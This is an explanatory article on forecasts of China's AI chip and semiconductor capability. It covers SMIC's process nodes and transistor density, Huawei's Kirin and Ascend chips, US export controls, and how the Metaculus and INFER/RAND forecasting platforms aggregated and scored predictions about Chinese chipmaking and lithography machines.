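# Forecasts of Chinese AI chip and semiconductor capability

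## Background on chipmaking, export controls and the forecasting platforms

Forecasts of Chinese semiconductor capability estimate how advanced a chip China's factories will be able to make by a given date, and how many chips they will produce. Most concern Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) and Huawei. SMIC is China's leading foundry (a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs). Huawei, the telecommunications group, designs the Ascend line of AI chips and increasingly relies on SMIC to make them. Forecasters compare SMIC with the Taiwanese foundry TSMC, and Ascend chips with those of the American designer Nvidia.

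Interest in such forecasts grew after October 2022, when the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 AI chips, according to an estimate cited in *Introduction to AI chip making in China* (Grunewald and Phenicie, 2023), and the number used to train a typical leading model was rising. The number of good chips China can make for itself therefore limits what its AI developers can build.

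### How a foundry makes a chip

A chip designer sends the foundry files describing the circuit's physical layout. The foundry starts with a polished disc of silicon called a wafer, usually 300 mm across. It coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shines ultraviolet light on it through a patterned mask, develops the exposed pattern and etches away the material underneath. It repeats this with different patterns and materials to build first the transistors and then the metal wiring that connects them. The whole process takes hundreds of steps. Another plant then cuts the wafer into individual chips, or dies, and tests and packages them.

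Each generation of this process is named in nanometres. The name once tracked the size of the transistors but is now a generation label, like 4G and 5G for mobile networks, and a "3 nm" transistor has a fin about 5 nm wide. Analysts therefore prefer to use transistor density, measured in millions of transistors per square millimetre (MTr/mm²). In a 2026 report on Huawei, the research group Epoch AI put TSMC's N3P process at roughly 224 MTr/mm² and N+3, SMIC's best process in mass production, at 113. The same report calls N+3 a 7 nm node in one passage and counts it among "5–7 nm equivalent" processes in another, so a forecaster asked whether SMIC will reach "5 nm" has to know whose label the question uses. Density estimates are rough and vary with the kind of circuit on the chip, but they put the foundries on one scale.

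What limits density is mainly the light. The finest half-pitch a machine can print in one exposure (half the distance from one line to the next) is roughly

half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength, NA measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather, and k₁ stands for everything else in the process, with a practical floor near 0.28. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nm and have an NA of 1.35, which gives about 40 nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nm and reach about 13 nm.

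A foundry without EUV can still print finer lines by multipatterning. The simplest version splits one dense layer between two masks, each carrying every second line, and exposes and etches them in turn. Another version prints a line, grows a thin film on both of its sides and removes the original, leaving two lines where there was one. Repeating the process gives four. TSMC proved the method in 2018, when it made its first 7 nm chips with DUV alone. Multipatterning is expensive because every extra pass ties up machines, has to line up with the previous one to within a few nanometres, and adds another chance of a defect. Lack of EUV therefore makes each further step slower and more expensive, but does not set a fixed limit at a particular node. Much of the disagreement over SMIC's future is about how much cost and waste China will tolerate.

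Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. It starts low on a new process and improves as engineers find the causes of defects. When Samsung and TSMC introduced their 3 nm processes in 2022, press reports put Samsung's initial yield at 10–20% and TSMC's at 60–80%. A foundry normally makes small trial quantities first ("risk production") and goes to volume only once the process is stable, which is one reason a working sample is weak evidence of volume production.

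Yield also depends on the size of the chip. If defects fall at random with density D, the chance that a die of area A has none is e^(−A×D). At an illustrative 0.2 defects per square centimetre, about 26% of 665 mm² dies would have no defects, compared with about 45% of 400 mm² dies. Huawei's Ascend 910C used two dies of about 665 mm², and its successor, the Ascend 950, uses two of about 400 mm². Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason for the change.

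The AI accelerators installed in data centres combine a logic die, which does the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Each stack consists of memory dies piled on top of one another and joined by vertical connections. The logic die and the HBM stacks sit side by side on an interposer, usually a slice of silicon dense with copper wiring, that carries data between them. A single logic die cannot grow much beyond 850 mm², so designers now put several in one package. Nvidia's H100 (2022) has one logic die and up to six HBM stacks, and its later Blackwell chips join two large dies with eight stacks.

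The scarcest part limits chip output, and for Huawei in 2026 that part is HBM rather than logic. Chips can improve without a better manufacturing process. Grunewald and Phenicie attribute most past gains in AI chip performance to design changes, such as computing with less precise numbers, rather than to smaller transistors.

### The export controls, 2019 to 2026

The first relevant restriction concerned EUV machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. In 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, withheld the licence ASML needed to ship one to China. SMIC could still buy DUV machines.

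In May 2020 the US Commerce Department widened its foreign direct product rule, under which the US claims control over goods made abroad with American tools. Every advanced foundry, including TSMC, uses such tools. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders and ended shipments in September 2020, which left SMIC as the obvious replacement.

On 7 October 2022 the United States extended its chip export controls from individual companies to China as a whole. The new rules banned the export to China of AI chips above a performance threshold, cut Chinese AI chip designers off from foreign foundries, and restricted sales of chipmaking equipment, components and design software. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, chips slowed just enough to fall below the threshold. Japan announced its own limits on equipment and materials in May 2023, and the Netherlands announced limits on equipment in June. In October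 2023 the United States revised its rules to cover the A800 and H800.

In December 2024 the Commerce Department extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), nearly all of which came from two South Korean firms, Samsung and SK Hynix, and the American firm Micron. Huawei had already stockpiled HBM, which complicates later estimates of what China can produce on its own.

A year later, in December 2025, President Trump loosened the controls by agreeing to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip one generation behind Blackwell. The chips would travel through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). In July 2026 the commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports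 to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). China also required import licences, which it granted case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August. Each company was understood to have American permission for up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

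The trade soon stopped. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in its third quarter, but its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts on 17 November 2026 that the company was no longer shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). In early December Washington still allowed H200 sales case by case, but Nvidia was not making any.

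Another US rule took effect two days after Kress spoke. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that rent out significant computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. It also gives foundries fewer ways to show that a chip made for an unvetted designer falls outside the controls. The second change is relevant to Huawei, whose 910C contained logic dies that TSMC made years after the two companies officially broke ties.

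The proposed MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and would give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls. Its supporters chose to attach it to the annual US defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported the move to add three export-control measures to the bill in July 2026. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

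On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the three measures. His was the last approval the sponsors needed to attach them, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Negotiators had by then softened the servicing clause. An earlier version banned ASML from servicing restricted tools in China, while the revised one would require American permission. One of the companion measures, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months. None of this was law on 4 December 2026. The servicing clause may matter more to forecasters than the ban on new sales, because SMIC's advanced lines run on foreign machines it already owns.

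### How the platforms turn opinions into a forecast

Metaculus is a public website where anyone can give a probability for a future event, or a range for a future quantity, and revise it at any time. INFER was a similar platform aimed at US policymakers. Every question on both platforms has written resolution criteria that define what counts as having happened.

Metaculus builds its community prediction from each person's latest forecast. It orders these forecasts from oldest to newest, gives the nth a weight proportional to e^√n, and takes the weighted median for yes-or-no questions. Suppose five people forecast whether a foundry will pass some threshold by the end of the year, and their latest answers, oldest first, are 10, 15, 20, 40 and 50%. The plain median is 20%. The weights are about 2.7, 4.1, 5.7, 7.4 and 9.4, and the running total first passes half of the total weight at the fourth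 forecast, so the community prediction is 40%. News can therefore move the community prediction considerably even if most forecasters never update their answers. INFER also combined its forecasts into one crowd estimate, broadly by giving more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records.

The Brier score measures the accuracy of such a forecast as the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. If the foundry passes the threshold, the crowd at 40% scores (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36, and the person who said 10% scores 0.81. If it does not, they score 0.16 and 0.01. Because the difference is squared, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes the probability is 40% can expect a score of 0.24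 by saying so, and 0.28 by saying 20% or 60%.

INFER added up the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles these figures, and ranked people by a relative Brier score, which compares each forecaster with the rest of the crowd on the same questions. Metaculus now ranks its users by a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. Neither score is very informative on a single question, because a 40% forecast is compatible with either outcome. It takes many resolved questions to check whether events given a 40% chance happen about 40% of the time.

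INFER grew out of Foretell, a pilot platform at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that covered Chinese chips from early on. One CSET post described four scenarios, based on whether China had access to foreign chips and to foreign chipmaking equipment. It proposed indicators for each, such as import values and the share of the top five equipment makers' revenue that came from China. If China lost access to both, CSET expected a desperate effort to build a domestic supply chain that would struggle with "anything more than legacy chip technologies". The October 2022 export rules moved China closer to that scenario, but SMIC has since done better than the scenario anticipated.

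In January 2022 Foretell became part of INFER. The University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security ran INFER with the software firm Cultivate Labs, using seed funding from Open Philanthropy. The research organisation RAND took over the platform in February 2024 and launched it as the RAND Forecasting Initiative that September. RAND (2024) reported that its semiconductor researchers were comparing the crowd's forecasts on Chinese lithography with those of RAND analysts.

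The initiative closed between May 2025, when it was still describing its ambitions, and 1 August 2026. RAND's archive notice gives no exact date. RAND counts 3,433 forecasters and 409 published questions over seven seasons. The archive preserves only the 298 questions that were scored, each with its outcome and a record of how the crowd forecast changed over time.

### The Metaculus tournament on Chinese AI chips

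The largest set of public questions on the subject is Metaculus' *Chinese AI Chips* (2023), a tournament that opened on 6 December 2023. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, wrote the questions. A second round on 11 January 2024 added broader questions about Chinese AI. The tournament now has 27 questions, offers no prize money and runs until January 2033.

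The organisers had two larger questions in mind: how AI systems built in China would compare with those of leading laboratories such as OpenAI, and whether anyone would attempt major, state-sanctioned smuggling of AI chips. Both depend on China's domestic chip supply, and a country that can make enough good chips has less reason to smuggle them.

Grunewald wrote the primer with Christopher Phenicie, an independent researcher, to give forecasters the background they needed. IAPS dated it 14 December 2023, and it also serves as a general introduction to the controls. Grunewald and Phenicie advised thinking in terms of inputs: design software, equipment and materials, technical knowledge, experienced staff, and money. China has supplied money more freely than the other inputs, but they doubted how well its chip firms could absorb more after corruption and waste in the state's main investment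 fund. They judged lithography machines to be China's most notable weakness.

Forecasters who learn from the same primer may also make the same mistakes. The primer took as its starting point SMIC's 7 nm-class N+2 process, which had reached volume production in 2023, five years after TSMC's equivalent.

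## Forecasts of SMIC's process nodes and the effect of the Kirin 9000S

### Expectations before September 2023

The first public evidence that SMIC could make 7 nm chips came in 2022 from MinerVa, a bitcoin-mining processor. TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart and sells its findings, found features in the processor small enough to count as 7 nm. The last SMIC process the firm had seen was 14 nm. In *SMIC's Next Generation Process*, Jason Abt wrote for TechInsights that SMIC had worked on 7 nm for years but, without EUV, probably had "very limited" production capability. A mining chip is small and repeats one simple circuit many times, so a foundry can sell it even when yield is poor.

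INFER's forecasters considered much older technology. In August 2021 the platform asked what share of SMIC's revenue would come from chips of 28 nm or smaller, a size it described as the line between mid-range and high-end chips. According to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How will the percentage of SMIC revenue from 28 nm chips* (2021), the crowd forecast 12.47% for the second half of 2021, with an 80% range of 5.4% to 23.7%. The outcome, averaged over four quarters, was 15.11%. In a RAND Forecasting Initiative version that divided the possible outcomes into bands, 30 forecasters together put the chance of a share of 15% or more at about one in three. For later years the crowd expected a slow rise, to 24% in late 2024 and 33% in the first half of 2025.

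The crowd was therefore slightly too pessimistic about the one period INFER scored, but the result fell well within the crowd's range. The measure counts 28 nm and 7 nm chips together, so it is little guide to what people expected at the leading edge.

A second INFER question, open from 17 March 2022 to 17 September 2023, was still running when Huawei's new phone appeared. It was about which companies would start volume production at 3 nm or smaller. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Of the following companies, which will start volume production* (2022) lists only Intel, Samsung and TSMC as options, so it has no forecast for SMIC that the phone could have changed. Samsung and TSMC both succeeded, but the archive shows a final crowd forecast of 0% for each, probably because of how it stored options that were already settled. INFER's rule for resolving the question was to go by the name the manufacturer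 gave its node, "not any particular physical measurement".

Neither INFER question gives odds on SMIC's best process before and after the phone's release, and the Metaculus tournament opened three months after the release, so it has no earlier forecasts to compare. Evidence that expectations changed has to come from what specialists wrote.

### What the Kirin 9000S changed

In August 2023 TechInsights examined Huawei's Mate 60 Pro and found that the phone's Kirin 9000S was the first commercial chip it had seen from SMIC's N+2 process (TechInsights, *Huawei Matebook Contains Kirin X90, using SMIC 7nm (N+2) Technology*, 2025). The chip was a step back in manufacturing for Huawei, because TSMC had made its predecessor, the Kirin 9000, on a 5 nm process. Between the two chips, Huawei had bought phone chips from Qualcomm, and export controls had limited it to 4G versions (Ahmad and Wagner, *Is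 SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, SemiAnalysis, 2026).

MinerVa had already shown that SMIC could print 7 nm features. The surprise in 2023 was that SMIC could make a complex processor in the quantities a flagship phone needs. LaPedus's *Can China Make 5nm Chips?* quotes Krish Sankar, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, who put the yield below 40% at launch and at 60–70% by mid-2025. By then SMIC could process about 20,000 7 nm wafers a month, and Huawei was taking about 15,000 of them. The consultant Sam Wang gave lower estimates, with yields of 25% to 46% for a Huawei phone processor and two Huawei AI accelerators. Large accelerators yield worse than phone chips, which may account for part of the difference. Both men made their estimates from outside SMIC.

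The phone was also weaker evidence of Chinese self-sufficiency than of technical skill. Grunewald and Phenicie pointed out that SMIC had used foreign equipment and that SK Hynix had made the phone's memory, which probably came from a stockpile.

Specialists soon turned to the next node, 5 nm. SemiAnalysis' *China AI and Semiconductors Rise*, a reaction to the phone chip, called the existing lithography restrictions "flimsy" and discussed the prospect of a 5 nm process at SMIC. Grunewald and Phenicie were more cautious in their December 2023 primer. They thought a foundry might reach high-volume 5 nm production without EUV, but with substantially lower yield, and they considered EUV crucial below 5 nm. Between 2022 and the end of 2023, the doubt had shifted from whether SMIC could make 7 nm chips in quantity to whether it could make 5 nm chips at a tolerable cost.

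### Two false alarms and the Kirin 9030

Reports that SMIC had reached 5 nm began soon after the Kirin 9000S appeared. In December 2023 Huawei started selling the Qingyun L540, a laptop with a chip listed as 5 nm. A teardown soon showed that TSMC had made the chip in 2020, before Huawei lost access to TSMC's manufacturing. The chip came from Huawei's stockpile, so it was not evidence of what SMIC could make.

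The second false alarm came in May 2025, when Huawei launched the MateBook Fold laptop without disclosing how its Kirin X90 processor was made. Chinese media reported that SMIC had made it on a new 5 nm process. TechInsights took the laptop apart and announced in June that SMIC had used N+2, the same process it had used for the Mate 60 Pro's chip almost two years earlier. Sankar believed that SMIC had a "5.5nm" process on a pilot line, with yields below 20%, and LaPedus reported that some observers expected it to go into production in 2026.

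A new process arrived slightly sooner, in the Kirin 9030 of the Mate 80 Pro Max. On 11 December 2025, TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified it as N+3, a scaled version of SMIC's 7 nm technology, and judged it "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes TSMC and Samsung sell. TechInsights has not labelled N+3 consistently. In June, before the process had appeared, the firm referred to it as SMIC's 5 nm node. A week after the 11 December report, TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) described N+3 as "approaching 5nm-class technology". Its later *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* returned to the stricter wording.

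SemiAnalysis, which has set up a teardown laboratory to compete with TechInsights, published measurements in June 2026. Ahmad and Wagner put N+3 at 113.4 MTr/mm², compared with 107.7 for TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process. They used the Bohr metric, which gives 60% of the weight to a simple logic gate and 40% to a larger circuit that stores one bit. Two lengths largely determine the result: the height of the standard rows in which designers place logic (cell height) and the distance between neighbouring transistor gates (gate pitch). With similar cell designs,

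density ∝ 1 / (cell height × gate pitch)

Ahmad and Wagner measured N+3 and projected two possible successors. Their dimensions for N+2 imply a density of about 93.

| SMIC process | Cell height | Gate pitch | Density (MTr/mm²) | Comparable process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N+2 (2023) | 252 nm | 63 nm | about 93 | 7 nm class |
| N+3 (2025) | 228 nm | 57 nm | 113.4 | TSMC N6 |
| N+4 (projected) | 198 nm | 54 nm | 137.8 | TSMC N5, Samsung SF4 |
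| N+5 (projected) | 170 nm | 53 nm | 163.6 | Intel 18A, high-performance cells |

N+3 is thus about 22% denser than N+2, but it required more difficult multipatterning. The wires in the lowest metal layer repeat every 32.5 nm, which is too close for double patterning, so SMIC had to use quadruple patterning. Headlines noted that this spacing is tighter than the 36 nm in Intel's newest laptop chips, but the comparison covers only one layer of local wiring. The layers above it, at 38 and 40 nm, are near the limit of double patterning, and at least one of them would also need quadruple patterning on Ahmad and Wagner's path to N+4. Ahmad and Wagner find each change on that path plausible alone, but expect making all of them together to be harder than the move from N+2 to N+3. N+5 would require SMIC to move power wiring to the back of the wafer, which it has not yet done in a product.

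SMIC can move to a denser process without catching up. After the N+3 measurements, TechInsights' newsletter *The Chip Insider* put SMIC six years behind, up from four in 2023. Grunewald and Phenicie had put N+2 five years behind TSMC's equivalent, so estimates can differ by a year depending on which processes are compared. SemiAnalysis, a rival teardown firm, also concluded that China is not closing the gap with Intel, Samsung and TSMC.

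### The Metaculus forecasts for 2030

The Metaculus crowd is much more optimistic. Metaculus' *Will a Chinese fab achieve volume production at &lt;N nm nodes* (2023) has separate forecasts for 5, 3 and 2 nm and closes on 1 January 2030. Grunewald posted it under the username DerMannOhneEigenschaften. The crowd is small. A copy of another of Grunewald's questions, *How many 8"-equivalent wafers will SMIC ship in each quarter of 2024?* (2023), stored in November 2025, listed 38 forecasters for the node series. Stored copies also give the community prediction for a related question, whether a Chinese process will exceed 150 MTr/mm² by 2027.

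| Copy stored | 5 nm or below before 2030 | 3 nm or below before 2030 | 2 nm or below before 2030 | Above 150 MTr/mm² by 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 98% | 81% | 28% | 70% |
| November 2025 | 99% | 91% | 50% | 79% |
| June 2026 | 99% | 90% | 49% | 76% |

Most of the rise came before TechInsights identified N+3 in December 2025. The SemiAnalysis measurements and the conclusion that N+3 fell short of 5 nm then moved each of the four crowd forecasts by no more than three points.

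Epoch AI expects that SMIC won't be able to print transistors denser than a 5 nm equivalent until at least the end of the decade. This is compatible with the crowd's 99% probability for 5 nm, since N+4 would be enough. The two forecasts first conflict at 3 nm, to which the crowd gives a 90% probability.

Node labels could explain some of it. If a forecast is judged by the manufacturer's own name for a process, as INFER's was, SMIC could in principle reach 3 nm by announcing a process with that name. SMIC has so far published no roadmap with such names, so outsiders have supplied them. TechInsights has called N+3 a "5nm" process, TD Cowen has apparently called it "5.5nm", and SemiAnalysis has called it a third-generation 7 nm process. Comparing SMIC's processes with foreign ones by name is no more reliable. The projected N+5 would match the density of the high-performance form of Intel's 18A,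 whose name stands for 1.8 nm. A generous judge could therefore call N+5 a 2 nm-class process, although it would be far less dense than TSMC's 3 nm.

Judging by transistor density, 90% looks much too high. TSMC's N3E, a 3 nm process, fits about 216 million transistors per mm², according to the estimate in Grunewald and Phenicie's primer. That is 1.9 times the figure for N+3. SMIC's density rose about 22% between the Mate 60 Pro and the Mate 80 Pro Max, a little over two years apart, and even N+5 would be about a quarter less dense than N3E.

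Some forecasters may instead expect China to have its own EUV machines in time. In June 2026 the community gave an 87% probability to a Chinese volume process using EUV before 2033, whereas Epoch AI thinks Chinese EUV machines will probably not arrive until after 2030. But the community gives a slightly higher probability to 3 nm before 2030 than to EUV before 2033, so at least some forecasters must expect 3 nm without EUV, or a lenient definition of 3 nm. Epoch AI says SMIC could go further with DUV at greater cost and risk, so the limit it describes is partly economic. Even so, the community's 3 nm forecast makes more sense as a prediction of what people will call SMIC's process than of how dense it will be.

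### The 150 MTr/mm² question

Using a density threshold instead of a node name replaces one problem with another, as the question with the 150 MTr/mm² threshold shows. That question, Metaculus' *Will a Chinese fab achieve a process with a density of greater* (2023), opened with the rest of the tournament and closes on 1 January 2027. In July 2025 its forecast stood at 75%, with 25 forecasters and a range of 65–86%. It had 29 forecasters later that year.

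A true 5 nm equivalent would still miss the threshold of 150, since TSMC's N5 process is only on a par with the 137.8 that SemiAnalysis projects for N+4. Epoch AI's figure for N+4, 137, is also below the threshold. With a gate pitch of 54 nm, SMIC would need to cut its cell height from 228 to about 182 nm to reach 150, but Ahmad and Wagner think N+4 could get to 198 nm. On a conventional count, then, SMIC would need a process beyond N+4 by the end of 2026.

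Huawei calculates transistor density differently. TechNode's *Huawei unveils Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (2026) reported that when Huawei launched the chip in September 2026, it said density had risen from 155 to 238 MTr/mm². The lower figure is Huawei's own for its 2025 generation and already exceeds 150. The higher figure relies on LogicFolding, Huawei's name for splitting a block of logic between two dies and bonding them face to face, which shortens the wires between the parts and helps speed and power use. Huawei counts the transistors in both layers but the area they cover only once, which also raises the figure.

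The new chip went into the Mate XT 2 folding phone and then, on 1 October, the Mate 90 Pro Max. The cheaper Mate 90 and Mate 90 Pro use the Kirin 9030 and 9035, according to Chu (2026), in *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones*. In June, Sohail (2026), in *New Kirin SoC In The Mate 90 Said To Match TSMC’s 3nm*, had relayed a more optimistic rumour that the Mate 90's processor could match TSMC's 3 nm process.

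The technology channel Geekerwan had a laboratory slice the chip open, and Bùi reported the results on 3 October in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*. The upper die, which holds most of the computing circuits, was made on SMIC's N+3 process, and the lower die, which holds cache and input-output circuits, on the older N+2. About 80,000 vertical connections link the chip to the material beneath it, and the space around them takes up about 8% of the lower die's usable area. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed the processes, but if Geekerwan is right, Huawei's densest phone chip required no new SMIC process.

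Stacking alone does not account for Huawei's number. Adding SemiAnalysis' density for N+3 to the implied one for N+2 gives about 206, so a figure of 238 must also come from a more generous way of counting transistors. A rough correction is possible if Huawei's 155 describes N+3, which SemiAnalysis measured at 113. Shrinking 238 in the same proportion gives about 174. The answer to the Metaculus question then depends on two choices:

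| Who measures | One layer | Two stacked layers |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 155: yes | 238: yes |
| SemiAnalysis | 113: no | about 174: yes |

Three of the four combinations give a yes, but they are not equally good readings. The question is about a *process*, which determines how densely a foundry can print each die, and stacking happens after the dies are printed. Counting stacked layers would also raise the density of other companies' chips. Ahmad and Wagner applied Huawei's method to AMD's MI450X, an AI chip with TSMC dies on two levels, and got a theoretical 460 MTr/mm² in 2026, compared with the 295 on Huawei's roadmap for 2031. A comparison between foundries needs to use the density of a single layer, measured by the same independent party, and on that basis the answer so far is no.

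The crowd's forecast was already at 70% in October 2024, more than a year and a half before Huawei presented the idea of stacking in May 2026, so stacking cannot explain the initial optimism. Forecasters seem to have expected SMIC's ordinary progress to be faster than it has been. The question's title requires a Chinese foundry to "achieve" such a process and does not mention volume production, so a convincing demonstration might be enough. In early December 2026, with less than four weeks left, a forecast of 76% would make sense only for someone who expected Metaculus to accept Huawei's own figures.

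## Forecasts of Chinese lithography machines

SMIC prints its advanced chips on imported machines. China bought about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, and Dutch controls still allow it to import one suitable model, ASML's NXT:1980Di. This is an immersion machine, which uses a layer of pure water above the wafer to focus light more tightly. American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) describes China's access to such machines as a critical gap in the controls. If the MATCH Act or a similar measure closes the gap, SMIC will need Chinese immersion machines to add 7 nm capacity. To go far beyond 5 nm at a bearable cost, it will need EUV machines, which ASML cannot sell to China.

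A foundry needs a lithography machine that processes wafers quickly, runs for months without trouble, and places each pattern accurately on the one below it (overlay). A machine that can only print one fine pattern in a laboratory is still far from meeting those requirements. Tom's Hardware reports that ASML's best immersion machine handles 330 wafers an hour with an overlay of 2.5 nm. Overlay is especially important to SMIC because it relies on multipatterning. Electron-beam writers are extremely precise, but they draw a circuit point by point. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* explains that this makes them useful for research but far too slow for volume production.

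EUV machines are even harder to build. Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* describes a light source in which a laser strikes 50,000 droplets of tin a second, turning them into plasma that gives off EUV light. Air and most other materials absorb this light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. ASML shipped its first EUV demonstration machines in 2006, and chipmakers began commercial production with EUV in 2019.

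### INFER's questions and RAND's comparison

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), founded in 2002, is China's oldest lithography company. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment Co. list a new lithography machine* (2022) concerned whether SMEE would add a machine to its website, where the best one listed was for 90 nm chips. Sixty forecasters put the chance of a new listing that year at 3%, and SMEE listed none. The Brier score is 0.0009, but the question was easy, since SMEE built its 90 nm machine in 2011 and has sold almost none.

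INFER asked two harder questions in October 2024. Ying Yi Dang, a technology fellow at RAND, helped write them for a project on how China might respond to the export controls. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce DUV (ArFi) photolithography machines* (2024) required an immersion DUV machine that could process at least 140 wafers an hour before 1 January 2026. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines* (2024) required an EUV machine that could process 90 wafers an hour before 1 January 2030. Each threshold was about half the speed of a leading ASML machine, and machines used only for research, prototyping or demonstration did not count. When forecasting ended on 30 November 2024, the crowd gave the DUV machine a 37% chance and the EUV machine a 45% chance.

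INFER never scored or formally resolved either question, but the evidence is clear enough to answer the DUV question no. SMIC was still testing a Chinese immersion machine in September 2025, and the first reports of manufacture for customers came in July 2026. The crowd's 37% forecast therefore has a Brier score of 0.37² ≈ 0.14, or 0.27 on INFER's doubled scale. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* (2024) shows that the crowd's forecast was 25% in the first days of November, which would have scored 0.25² ≈ 0.06. It rose to 37% over the next three and a half weeks.

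RAND also ran a Delphi panel on the subject, in which experts give estimates, see the group's answers and reasoning, and then revise their estimates. RAND's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* (May 2026) compares the panel with the crowd. According to ThinkTankWeekly (2026), a site that summarizes think-tank reports, the two groups named similar factors, but the experts were "slightly more accurate" and put more emphasis on how little time China had.

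Only the DUV question had reached its deadline, so the comparison of accuracy rests on one event. Because that question resolved "no", whichever group gave the lower probability scored better. A panel that had forecast 30%, for example, would have scored 0.09, better than the crowd's 0.14. If a Chinese machine had passed the threshold, the same panel would have scored 0.49, worse than the crowd's 0.40.

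### ASML's history as a base rate

In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, and the publication The Substrate estimated when Chinese lithography would reach two demanding milestones: large-scale commercial use of immersion machines capable of 7 nm production, and of EUV machines capable of 5 nm. They measured how long ASML and its customers took to reach each milestone and added that time to a Chinese starting date.

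The range of 2032 to 2038 comes from two calculations. The earlier date counts from the start of each industry's work. Nikon delivered the first DUV research machine to a chip factory in 1988, 30 years before TSMC began commercial 7 nm production with DUV in 2018. Adding 30 years to SMEE's founding in 2002 gives 2032. The later date counts from ASML's first commercial DUV machine in 1991, 27 years before TSMC's 7 nm production. Adding 27 years to 2011, when SMEE had its first comparable machine, gives 2038.

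The second way to forecast progress is to match China's best current machine to an older ASML one. For DUV, the closest candidate was a 28 nm prototype from Yuliangsheng, a company tied to Huawei through its parent, SiCarrier. AI Futures Project judged it similar to ASML's 2007 machines. ASML took eight more years to ship the NXT:1980Di, and TSMC took another three to reach 7 nm production.

For EUV, AI Futures Project compared a Chinese prototype that Reuters described in December 2025 to the demonstration machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008. The prototype is in a Shenzhen laboratory, where former ASML engineers worked under aliases, according to Notebookcheck. The builders used parts from older ASML machines and from ASML's suppliers, and about 100 recent graduates were reverse-engineering components. The prototype produced EUV light but had not yet made a chip.

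| Milestone | Method | Time added | Chinese starting date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm-capable DUV | Whole industry | 30 or 27 years | 2002 or 2011 | 2032–2038 |
| 7 nm-capable DUV | Matching machines | 8 or 11 years | 2025 | 2033–2036 |
| 5 nm-capable EUV | Whole industry | 23 years | 2015 or 2021 | 2038–2044 |
| 5 nm-capable EUV | Matching machines | 12 or 14 years | 2025 | 2037–2039 |

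AI Futures Project lists reasons to adjust these starting points in both directions. China knows which approach worked, so it can skip xenon, which ASML tried as the fuel for its light source before settling on tin. Hackers and former employees have taken ASML's secrets to China, and Chinese engineers can take apart the many machines the country already owns. Money is less of a constraint for China than it was for ASML's suppliers, who needed a business case before they invested. The third phase of China's main chip investment fund has $48 billion to deploy, with lithography as an explicit target. AI may also speed up the software and simulation work, though ASML's record gives no evidence of how much.

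Most of the reasons for delay concern what happens after the machine works. ASML refined its EUV machines on real wafers alongside TSMC, whose EUV director described the two companies as "one team". Chinese chipmakers have preferred to buy from ASML whenever they could, and they have less experience telling lithography faults from faults elsewhere in the process. One missing component can hold up a whole machine, and ASML also had suppliers that already led the world, such as Zeiss for optics and Trumpf for lasers. Chinese firms supply less than 1% of the light-sensitive chemicals used in the main kinds of DUV lithography and have barely started on those for EUV.

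Because the forecast is based on one company, it also depends heavily on which dates are used. The 30 years to 7 nm production include long periods when no customer wanted 7 nm chips, because the industry was still moving through earlier nodes. A latecomer does not have to wait for demand to develop. The range of 2032 to 2038 reflects uncertainty about which dates to use, but does not account for the possibility that China works faster or slower than ASML did.

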